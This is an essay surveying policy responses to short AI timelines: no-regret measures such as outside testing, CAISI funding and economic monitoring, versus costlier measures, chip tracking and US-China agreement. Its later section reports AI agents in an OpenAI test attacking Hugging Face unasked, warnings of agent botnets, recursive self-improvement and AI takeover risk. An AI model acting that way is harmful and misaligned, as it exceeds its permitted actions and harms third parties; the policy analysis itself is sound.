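# Policy for short AI timelines: outside evaluation, economic monitoring, frontier lab security, and the case against

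## How a forecast of AI's arrival becomes a question for policy

An AI timeline is an estimate of how long it will take artificial intelligence to reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Timelines became a policy question when some of the people building the most capable systems began to predict dates only a few years away. Many of the things a government could do in response also take years, such as staffing a testing body, passing a law or building a power station. If the early dates are right, governments therefore have to start some of this work before anyone can confirm them. Some of it will be wasted, and possibly harmful, if the dates are wrong.

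The meaning of a "short" timeline has changed. In her newsletter *Rising Tide*, Helen Toner (2025) describes the debate before ChatGPT, when "short" meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. People who believed in short timelines wanted to start at once on safety research, international agreement and the security of AI companies, because all of these might take decades. Their opponents saw no evidence that AI would get very advanced in the next 30 years or so, and wanted attention to go to existing harms such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Toner thinks this was a perfectly sensible disagreement, whoever was right.

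A short timeline now means a few years, and 10 to 20 years counts as long. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example of each in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a new country of highly intelligent people could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, puts his median date for the full automation of remote work at 2045. Timelines may have shortened less outside the AI field. One reader of Toner's essay replied that a room of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI might soon take their jobs, though this is only an anecdote.

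A single year is also a poor summary of what most forecasters believe, because they spread their probability over many years, usually with a peak fairly soon and a long tail. Ord points to Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure in the short-timelines camp. His curve peaks in 2028, but he puts the chance of arrival by then at only 27%, with a median of 2030 and a tail running past 2050. A minister who hears "four years" will probably take it to mean between three and five. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same curve. One person says that AI could transform the world in a few years, another that it will more likely take 10 or 20, and both can be right.

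### What is supposed to arrive

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. That is the main definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, and it is close to the one in OpenAI's founding charter. Language models drafted most of the study's text under the direction of human researchers, who checked it. The study also lists several alternative definitions. Some forecasters mean AI that matches the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, while others focus on AI that automates nearly all of AI research. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

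Toner mostly avoids the term AGI because experts use it in different ways. Ord defends such vague terms by comparing their users to hikers climbing towards a cloud, who can sensibly plan for being inside it even though they can't say at which step they enter. He adds that these terms become less useful as we get closer to what they describe, and that it is already debatable whether current systems qualify.

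"Powerful AI" is a looser term. It means AI capable enough to greatly change economies and security. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which conveys the scale he expects but would be hard to write into a statute.

Even people who agree on a definition may be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three. Capability arrives when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use that ability in widely adopted products and workflows. Social transformation begins when large effects appear in productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance between states. Computer scientists tend to forecast capability, while economists tend to forecast transformation, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major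 effect on jobs until 2045 need not contradict each other. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment.

The length of the gaps for AI is disputed. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted electric power. But software spreads over the internet almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the three stages but warn against assuming that the gaps between them will match those of earlier technologies.

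The distinction matters for policy because different measures respond to different stages. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a worry from the day it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access to it, so security measures have to respond to capability. Retraining schemes and unemployment insurance can respond to observed effects on jobs, although legislatures and agencies need years to build such schemes, and a sudden wave of displacement would arrive before they were ready. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

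### Clark's two lists

In March 2025 Jack Clark, in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, set out the difficulty in a form that has proved useful. He believed that powerful AI would arrive soon, probably within the current US presidential term, and he wanted to be more open about it. But he was uneasy about recommending policies that made sense only if he was right. Until then he had pushed for measures that would help in any case, and he named four:

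- building up a network of outside organisations able to measure and evaluate AI systems;
- getting governments to monitor the economy more closely, so that they can see changes that AI causes;
- investing in chip manufacturing, electricity generation and similar inputs;
- investing more in the security of the companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

Clark called these "no regret" actions. They would be worth taking whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040, because each either helps institutions see and handle technological change or gives companies the means to build and secure better technology.

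In outside evaluation, people who do not work for a developer review its safety practices or test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The evaluators may work for a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or for a private organisation such as METR.

Lab security mainly means protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Labs have to protect the weights from both outside hackers and their own staff.

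Economic monitoring means regularly measuring who uses AI and for what, and what happens to jobs, wages and output. AI companies can contribute records of how customers use their models, as Anthropic does in its Economic Index, but governments have data that no AI company has.

Clark then asked whether his four measures would be enough if the people with the shortest timelines were right and powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027. He answered, "Almost certainly not!" He thought very short timelines might call for more extreme steps, and described three that people would probably regret if AI came late.

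The first was a massive increase in security at the frontier labs. It would reduce the risk of hacking and insider threats, but it would also make life extremely unpleasant for the people working there. If powerful AI turned out to be far off, the measure would have slowed technological progress for little benefit, and labs that found it onerous might drop it after a while. Their security could then be lax when it mattered most.

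Mandatory third-party testing before a model's release was another. Companies were doing such testing voluntarily when Clark wrote. A mandate would add friction to AI development and, like heavy security, invite a backlash. Clark saw a preview of that backlash in the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill.

His last example was loud public warnings, perhaps with demonstrations of specific misuses of AI, to get policymakers' attention. If the misuse did not then occur, the people who had warned of it would look alarmist, and the next warning would get less attention. Such warnings are also dangerous on any timeline, because a vivid account of a misuse may give someone the idea.

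Clark did not say which of the three he would choose. He called the questions "incredibly challenging", acknowledged that it is reasonable for people to look to the labs and to people like him for answers, and asked for a wider discussion.

### Regret as a test

A no-regret measure is a policy worth adopting whether powerful AI comes soon or late. A timeline-contingent measure is worth adopting only if it comes soon, or only if it comes late. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction and note that it applies to inaction too. A wait-and-see approach to workforce policy is a bet on long timelines, just as strict near-term safety requirements are a bet on short ones. Ord compares a minister who picks the convenient end of the credible range of timelines to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

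A forecast of AI's arrival matters to policy when a measure is worth taking only if powerful AI comes soon. Suppose a measure costs C and is worth S if powerful AI comes soon and L if it comes late. If S and L are both larger than C, the measure is worth taking whatever the forecast. If only S is larger, the measure is worth taking in expectation when the probability of early arrival exceeds (C − L)/(S − L). With invented numbers, a measure that costs 10 and is worth 100 in the early case and nothing in the late one is worth taking at any probability above 10%, so one can support it without thinking short timelines likely. But the harm Clark worries about is mostly backlash, which makes L negative. If a false alarm does 50 units of damage to later efforts, the threshold rises from 10% to 40%. Two people with the same timeline can therefore disagree about mandatory testing because they expect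 different amounts of backlash, and it is not obvious that better forecasting would bring them to agree.

Clark offers no such numbers, or any probability at which he would move from his modest measures to the more burdensome ones. His two lists also overlap, despite their labels. He calls for "deeper investments" in lab security on one and a massive increase on the other, and mandatory testing would add a legal requirement to the evaluation network he wants anyway. The argument over these two measures is largely about how much to invest in security and whether the law should require testing.

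Clark has an interest in the answer. He co-founded the frontier lab Anthropic and heads its research institute. When the company went public on 19 November 2026, its seven co-founders together kept 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). By then Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so public investment in chips and electricity would help to supply what it buys. Two of the three measures that he expected people to regret would place burdens on companies like his own. A general belief that powerful AI is near also presumably helps a frontier lab's share price. These interests are a reason to have someone with less at stake check how he sorted the measures, though they don't show that he sorted them wrongly.

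His company has since reclassified one of the measures. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the steps safety advocates had favoured so far, including transparency laws and the collection of data on AI's labour effects, "are not enough". Anthropic now proposes requiring qualified third parties to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four kinds of risk: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would have the power to block a model that failed. Clark has also argued for stronger regulation. The Standard's *Anthropic co-founder renews call for robust regulation of frontier AI* reports that he told an audience in Bangkok in October 2026 that the toys he buys for his children are more regulated than the AI he works on.

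Amodei's argument for binding rules is only partly based on a forecast. He still expects powerful AI within a year or two if present trends continue, but he argues for the rules on the grounds that the risks "are clearly here". His main evidence is the cyber ability of an existing model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If he is right, the case for mandatory testing no longer depends on a short timeline in the way Clark supposed in 2025. However, this is also the judgement of a company with a stake in which rules get written.

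### Four positions

Some people would stop at measures like those on Clark's first list. They argue that nobody can predict when powerful AI will arrive, and that a government that builds up its ability to test, measure and protect will be better prepared whenever it does. Others argue that these measures are too little if powerful AI is near, that the chance of this is large enough to act on, and that the costly measures have to start now because they can't be improvised later.

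Other critics disagree with both because they think timelines should not steer policy. Some argue that such policy follows industry hype, because the most striking forecasts come from companies that gain money and influence when others believe them, and that it draws attention away from present harms and towards a speculative future. Others object to securitisation, which means presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. They argue that it turns AI policy in harmful directions.

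Disagreement over these policies is only partly about the forecast. Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still choose differently, because they value different outcomes, work under different constraints and tolerate different risks. There are also factual questions about whether outside evaluation, lab security and economic monitoring work as their supporters claim. These matter to the no-regret case as much as to the costly one, since a test that misses the danger is of little use on any timeline. Of the two lines of criticism, the charge of hype depends more on AI being slow to arrive, and it would lose most of its force if powerful AI came in 2027. The objection to securitisation would still apply, because governments can respond badly to a real threat.

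## The case for measures that are useful whenever powerful AI arrives

This position does not depend on when powerful AI will arrive. A government that wants to respond well to it will need people who understand the technology, access to the companies' systems and the legal power to ask questions. These take years to acquire and do little harm if powerful AI arrives late. Clark's four "no regret" actions were an early version of this idea. Several research organisations have since turned it into detailed policy, and one has estimated the cost of part of it.

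### How the date drops out of the decision

Suppose a measure costs C and has benefit S if powerful AI comes soon and L if it comes later. If p is the probability that AI comes soon, the average benefit is pS + (1 − p)L. This has to exceed C, which gives the probability threshold (C − L)/(S − L).

Suppose, for illustration, that a measure costs 30 and is worth 100 in the early case and 10 in the late one. The threshold is 20/90, or about 22%, so a minister who puts the chance of early arrival at 30% should take the measure and one who puts it at 15% should not. The decision depends on the forecast. But suppose the government has only an even chance of getting the measure ready in time, and an unready measure is worth nothing in the early case. Then S, the expected value in the early case, falls to 50 and the threshold rises to 50%, so neither minister should go ahead, even though their forecasts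 haven't changed.

A cheaper measure with the same benefits, costing 8, is worth taking even at p = 0, because the late benefit of 10 covers the cost on its own. It is still worth taking given the doubt about readiness, since 50 is far more than 8. Supporters of this position are looking for measures like that, which they can find by keeping costs down or by choosing things that have other uses. For example, a system that detects new pathogens in wastewater would help against both engineered and natural viruses.

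### Preparing too much or too little

In their April 2026 RAND study, Sarma and colleagues set out the usual argument for leaning towards early dates. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, regulators may improvise badly, and it will be obvious who failed to act. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s has only paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring that it can use anyway.

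Sarma and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of precaution. Money and people committed to speculative scenarios are not available for present problems. Premature rules favour big firms that can afford to comply, put barriers in front of open-source developers and may hamper defensive uses of existing AI. These harms are easy to overlook beside a vivid catastrophe, because nobody can count the research that never happened. The asymmetry can also justify almost any amount of precaution, because one can defend each extra safety measure by pointing to some catastrophic risk. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend looking for actions that do reasonably well in many possible futures. Their examples are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination, none of which depends on which kind of AI system prevails.

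This is a framework for making decisions, and the study does not test whether using it improves them. Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of the study's text, and these policies would affect the companies that developed those models.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, take the asymmetry much further. Their essay, written at the Institute for Law & AI, rests on four assumptions:

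- there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years;
- nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to handle it;
- a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight in the end;
- the capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build.

They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate competently later. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026) described this as a third way between regulating and not regulating.

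The radical part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that even with a 95% chance of wasting the money, the other 5% would justify the cost a thousand times over in expectation. That requires success to be worth 20,000 times what the measure costs, or about $1.7 trillion for an agency with a budget of $84 million a year. Averting a catastrophe might well be worth that much, but their 5% is the chance of "some positive impact", which could be worth far less, and they don't estimate its size.

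Winter and Bullock are also less impressed by this kind of reasoning when other people use it to restrict AI. Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit of the technology. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits may also be unbounded, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They would say the two cases differ because a ban would reduce innovation, while their own proposals would only cost taxpayers money. That distinction is fair, but it makes their argument depend on choosing measures that don't hinder innovation.

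### What goes on the list

The most detailed list is a response to a public letter. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing" automated AI development, which means deliberately limiting the speed at which AI systems do AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, examined the letter's claims for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They found evidence of rapid progress towards automating the research, but much less on how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They thought some preparation was justified anyway, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. They set five conditions for any measure taken now:

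- It should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

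Only the third condition is about regret as the formula defines it. The others are meant to limit downsides that would not appear in any budget.

Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations, ranging from incident reporting to power lines. The one with the most specific numbers is that Congress give CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. They also cite an earlier proposal for 184 staff, and call both figures a minimum because managing a response to fully automated research would take much more. CAISI would place staff inside the frontier companies, organise a group of outside evaluators and have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official.

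The $84 million comes from an earlier Institute for Progress estimate of what CAISI would need to do the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives it. About $25 million would pay for developing tests and standards, and $14 million for running the tests and following AI progress at home and abroad. Another $10 million would go to sharing the results and working with industry, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. Most of the rest is for computing, contractors, managers and support staff. At the time, CAISI had about $15 million a year, part of it a loan. The Institute also estimated that $26 million would fund a limited version, which could run basic tests for the worst risks but would have to neglect many of its other tasks. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, close to the cost of the limited version.

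Other proposals are similar. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, has recommended $50–100 million, and in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* it urges Congress to protect CAISI's mission from political turnover. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged version with its own high-security computing would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November, House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill before the new Congress met that would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026)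 in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. These groups disagree about much else in AI policy, so their agreement on CAISI is some evidence that it deserves support.

A testing body also needs information, much of which the companies hold. Fist and colleagues want Congress to require developers to publish how they manage the risks of automated research, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They would rely on voluntary agreements for publishing scientific measurements, such as how much of a company's research AI now does. Winter and Bullock ask for much the same, plus outside audits to check that a company's safety plan is adequate and that the company follows it. They argue that reporting is almost no burden. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later dropped, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.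 Preparing the contents of that email would probably take more work than this suggests, but the burden is still small for firms of this size.

Some other proposals are for tools that nobody may ever use. If the United States and China wanted to limit automated AI research, each would need to check how the other was using its chips. At present that would probably take intrusive inspections or shutting data centres down. One alternative is to automatically re-run a small sample of a data centre's work and check that it matches what the owner declared, without exposing the rest. Fist and colleagues say that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on such methods. They propose a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to build prototypes, hold prize competitions and eventually construct a data centre whose use outsiders can verify. The cost is modest, and without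 the technology a future government that wanted a narrow agreement might have to choose between a total halt and no limits at all.

Anthropic (2025) had put a broader package to the White House in March 2025, when the administration was collecting ideas for its Action Plan. The company expected powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It asked the government to:

- build up its capacity to test models for national security risks, with classified computing to do it on;
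- tighten export controls on chips;
- help the labs to improve their security;
- add 50 gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027;
- find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and supply AI to help with it;
- add questions about AI use to the Census Bureau's surveys of households and businesses.

Many of these measures would be useful on any timeline. Adding a few survey questions costs almost nothing, and a government needs to be able to test models whatever year they become dangerous. The power target depends more on timing, because Anthropic derived it from a forecast that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts by 2027. If demand came later, someone would have paid for power stations and transmission lines before they were needed, though other customers could use some of the electricity. The procurement plan also has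 less to do with preparing for an uncertain future. It would create a very large customer for companies like Anthropic, though that doesn't make it a bad idea.

### When to go further

None of these groups thinks cheap preparation will always be enough, so each needs a way to decide when to do more. Sarma and colleagues would base security policy on demonstrated capability and economic adjustment on observed effects. Their approach to security requires governments to test AI systems before release. They would keep support for research, infrastructure and training steady whatever the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive.

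The case for these measures still depends somewhat on the forecast. Sarma and colleagues say that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is much worse than building a testing facility too early. That seems right for the testing facility but less obviously right for heavier security measures, which cost far more, so the rule leaves open how much security to buy. By contrast, the rule for economic adjustment works only if disruption takes years to unfold, as they acknowledge.

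They also suggest that planners reconsider if, for example, an AI system completes a software project of several weeks by itself, or AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying a fixed response to such events. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are also hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what they mean once a system has crossed them.

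This history can also support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps the milestones had so little effect because nobody had agreed beforehand how to respond to them. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to do some of this planning early. It would work with the companies and outside experts to set thresholds for automated research and plan what to do if a company crossed one. The government would then consider encouraging companies to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to putting existing AI to use. Fist and colleagues do not think today's automation justifies this, and their guidelines would be voluntary. They think most of the value lies in having made the plan.

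Winter and Bullock are willing to put conditional rules into law, with duties that take effect only when a stated condition is met. They want an agency to be able to update the definitions, and they use SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, to show why. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, its threshold would have been out of date almost at once, and changing it would have taken another bill. But flexible definitions also give unelected officials more power over an important technology.

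Anthropic set a similar condition in its 2025 submission. It said developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks, but that the government first needed the means to produce and weigh such evidence. When Anthropic called for mandatory tests in June 2026, much of the evidence came from its own model, and a government with a well-funded testing body would have been better able to check it.

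### What "no regret" leaves out

A measure can pass the test at every value of p and still be the wrong choice, because the money and people might achieve more elsewhere. The illustrative measure described earlier cost 8 and was worth at least 10. If the same resources could have produced 15 elsewhere, its real cost is 15, and it is worth taking only if the chance of early arrival is above about 6%. That threshold is low, but the decision again depends on when powerful AI is likely to arrive.

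For CAISI, this objection has little force on financial grounds. Its proposed budget is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter, and most forecasters' estimates would exceed a threshold of a few per cent. But technical staff are also scarce. The Institute for Progress budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee and still expects to need special pay rules for senior ones, because AI companies pay so much more. Time in Congress is scarcer still. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so an AI bill may well displace something else.

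The objection is stronger against the larger items. The Institute for Progress calls tighter export controls, faster permits for data centres and electricity grid reform "low-regret". It also cites a Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. It proposes special zones that communities could choose to join in return for guaranteed benefits. That is a reasonable answer to people who object to the noise or the electricity bills, but it will not satisfy those who think the country should build fewer data centres.

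These items also fit the formula poorly, because it assumes that a measure doesn't change p. More chips and electricity could bring powerful AI sooner and so raise p. Fist and colleagues respond that a longer American lead over China would let American companies put more of their computing into safety research. They estimate the lead at about eight months and think policy could extend it to more than two years in the best case. But the companies could also use the lead to go faster, and neither export controls nor power lines would stop them. Anyone who doubts that the companies would be careful has reason to put these measures in a different category from a testing body.

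Building up the state's capacity also carries risks. Winter and Bullock consider the worry that officials will use new capacities where they aren't needed, and the more serious worry that a government might use its new powers to entrench itself or punish its enemies. Because of the second worry, they leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite as a warning the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation. They propose choosing capacities that are hard to abuse, such as skill at testing models, and relying on oversight by elected politicians.

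Later events at CAISI suggest a more ordinary danger. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, published by Head Topics, reports that by late 2026 the center had been renamed CAISSI and had stopped publishing its assessments. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so its account deserves some caution. The department fired one director within days of hiring him, and the next resigned after a few months. Staff were reportedly asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that politics would colour the findings. The direct line to the White House that Fist and colleagues recommend could make CAISI more influential, but it could also worsen this problem. A testing body that cannot publish its findings is less useful on any timeline, so L is less certain to be positive than the argument assumes. Supporters can reply that this is a reason to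 give CAISI a legal footing, which it still lacked.

### Whether the institutions would be ready

This position is hardest to defend if powerful AI is close. Its supporters argue for starting now because institutions take years to build, but an institution that takes three years to build will not be ready if powerful AI arrives in 2027. Sarma and colleagues admit that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they describe may not mature in time. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and favour measures they can carry out quickly.

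Some of these measures can be taken quickly. The Institute for Progress points out that the Commerce Department could move money to CAISI from existing accounts and borrow staff from other agencies without waiting for Congress, although it calls the smaller of these steps piecemeal. Low-cost measures can also be worthwhile even if they are unlikely to be ready in time. The illustrative measure that cost 8 would still just justify its cost with only a one-in-ten chance of being ready for an early arrival, because its average benefit if powerful AI arrived early would be 10. An institution that isn't ready for the first powerful systems may still be ready for later ones, unless the first ones do irreversible damage.

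The federal government has already had something like a rehearsal for the arrival of powerful AI. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a marked jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks, the Institute for Progress says, the government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after Mythos was released, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still did not have access to it. The Institute was arguing for a bigger CAISI budget, so it had reason to stress the confusion. Even so, it is hard to see how a better-staffed testing body would have made things worse, whether or not more powerful AI was on its way.

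The rehearsal cannot show that a better-staffed government would be enough. A measure passes the test if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, even if it leaves most of the danger in place. Winter and Bullock accept that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing. They expect a prepared government to regulate less clumsily, but they do not say how it would get the heavier measures working in time if those also take years.

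## The case for costly measures if powerful AI is near

Suppose that if powerful AI arrives early, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that a good testing body would cut this to 9% (the numbers are invented). The testing body would be well worth funding, but most of the risk would remain. People who favour costlier measures think this is roughly the situation. In their view, moderate policies help most if AI arrives slowly, when governments would have had time to adapt anyway, and fail if it arrives soon, which is the case that matters.

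Proponents of costly measures argue that AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves. Governments would then have months to react, and some of the options they have now would never be available again. Proponents conclude that governments should take costly measures before anyone can prove the danger. Fist and colleagues, for example, accept the first part of this argument but recommend only inexpensive preparation.

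### Automated research and the time to react

AI models write 80% of Anthropic's code, according to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, and in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. If this continues, a model might eventually build its successor with no human involvement, which people in the field call full recursive self-improvement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this could do enormous good but might also make it harder for humans to keep control. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to in the near future.

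Some researchers doubt that the coding figures mean so much. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa accepts that the technology is helpful but doesn't see it as a game changer. "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't," he says. Simple arithmetic partly supports his doubt. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it eight times faster, the project is only about 1.8 times faster, because the experiments that fill the other half take as long as before. The speed-up becomes dramatic only if AI also shortens the experiments.

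The time governments would have to react is even less certain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They think that AI doing its own research might then produce substantially superhuman systems within "months or a few years". A legislature might pass a law in a few years, but probably not in months.

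In July 2026 a large group of AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. In September, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6–12 months a more capable group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he arrived at this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can coordinate to do harm, but it is little help in predicting how soon they could do it on that scale.

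### What governments could lose for good

The claim that options will close is the best developed part of the argument. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks whether governments that later wanted to restrain AI would still be able to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as do Scher and colleagues, who want to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans.

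Barnett's answer depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. A government can therefore prevent anyone from training a dangerous model by watching large data centres, but once such a model exists, the government would also have to watch small clusters almost everywhere. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because the weights of even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

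He also counts as dangerous any model that could substantially help develop a harmful successor. The labs are trying to build such models, so the point of no return might come well before an AI system could do catastrophic damage itself. He lists 15 developments that would weaken governments' ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
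| Almost impossible | Algorithms that need ever less computing; new kinds of AI, or models that become dangerous simply by running for longer; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release or theft of its weights; the release of AI that can operate and spread without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; chip production in many more places; training spread over many small sites; failure to restrict research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the US and China |
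| Possible | Methods of defeating chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to allow inspections; a lack of credible enforcement |

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The computing needed to train a dangerous model would therefore fall to a hundredth of today's amount in a little over four years at the slow rate, or just over one year at the fast rate. A limit on computing power might stay useful for several years or become nearly useless soon after governments agreed on it.

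Barnett's ratings are his own judgement. He also admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell when an AI system has become capable enough to set off dangerous development on its own. He concludes that governments should act early, because they may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it. This is a reasonable argument for inexpensive steps but a weaker one for expensive steps, because the threshold may be decades away or governments may already have passed it, and in either case rushing into expensive steps would achieve little.

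The steps he recommends are meant to cost relatively little today:

- find existing stocks of chips, and require new chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that report their location;
- keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that would probably refuse inspection;
- pay for research into ways of monitoring chips that could withstand interference by a state;
- require developers to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and their stocks of hardware;
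- exchange information with China, for instance on the locations of large data centres.

Most of these could go on a list of no-regret measures. An exception is his suggestion that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they would rent computing from large cloud companies instead. This would make chips easier to find, but it would also give those companies more control over who can do AI research.

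### Preparing for a deal with China

Nick Marsh reaches similar recommendations by thinking about how the arrival of powerful AI might go. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the research group AI Futures, uses four labels that the group had developed internally:

- **Plan A:** The United States and China agree to slow AI development down, perhaps over ten years, and check that the other side complies.
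- **Plan B:** The US government gets no strong agreement. It builds a lead of at least a year, if necessary by sabotaging rival projects, and then spends the lead on using AI to work out how to make AI safe.
- **Plan C:** Companies race with little government involvement, but those in front have some concern about safety and hope to get far enough ahead to slow down later.
- **Plan D:** Companies race and the leader is not concerned, though a handful of its employees work on the risks.

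Marsh thinks Plans C and D are the most likely and Plan A the least. His wording is loose, but he seems to mean that Plan A would at least halve the risk of a takeover by AI, or by people using it, compared with Plan B. He doesn't derive this figure. His main worry about Plan B is that nobody has a good way to end the race. The United States could try to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems it might not be able to trust. China could anticipate either move and escalate. The two countries could also make a deal later, but by then there would be many more chips to find.

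Marsh therefore wants the government to understand what is happening and to be ready to negotiate. To help it understand, he proposes a Joint Select Committee on AGI, with members from both houses of Congress, its own expert staff and a two-year limit. It could hold hearings, receive classified information and compel the heads of the labs to testify. Existing committees have too much else to do. Marsh also likes that the new one would give access to a varied group of politicians, because he worries that a few people could use AI to seize power. The executive branch needs experts too, and he suggests borrowing them from universities and nonprofits or creating a reserve corps.

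To prepare for negotiations, the government would start a registry of where powerful AI chips are and who owns them. Marsh thinks intelligence agencies could find a large share of the world's AI chips without foreign help, because data centres are large and give off a lot of heat. Within the United States, the government could probably use existing powers to demand the information from owners. It could later compare its records with a Chinese registry.

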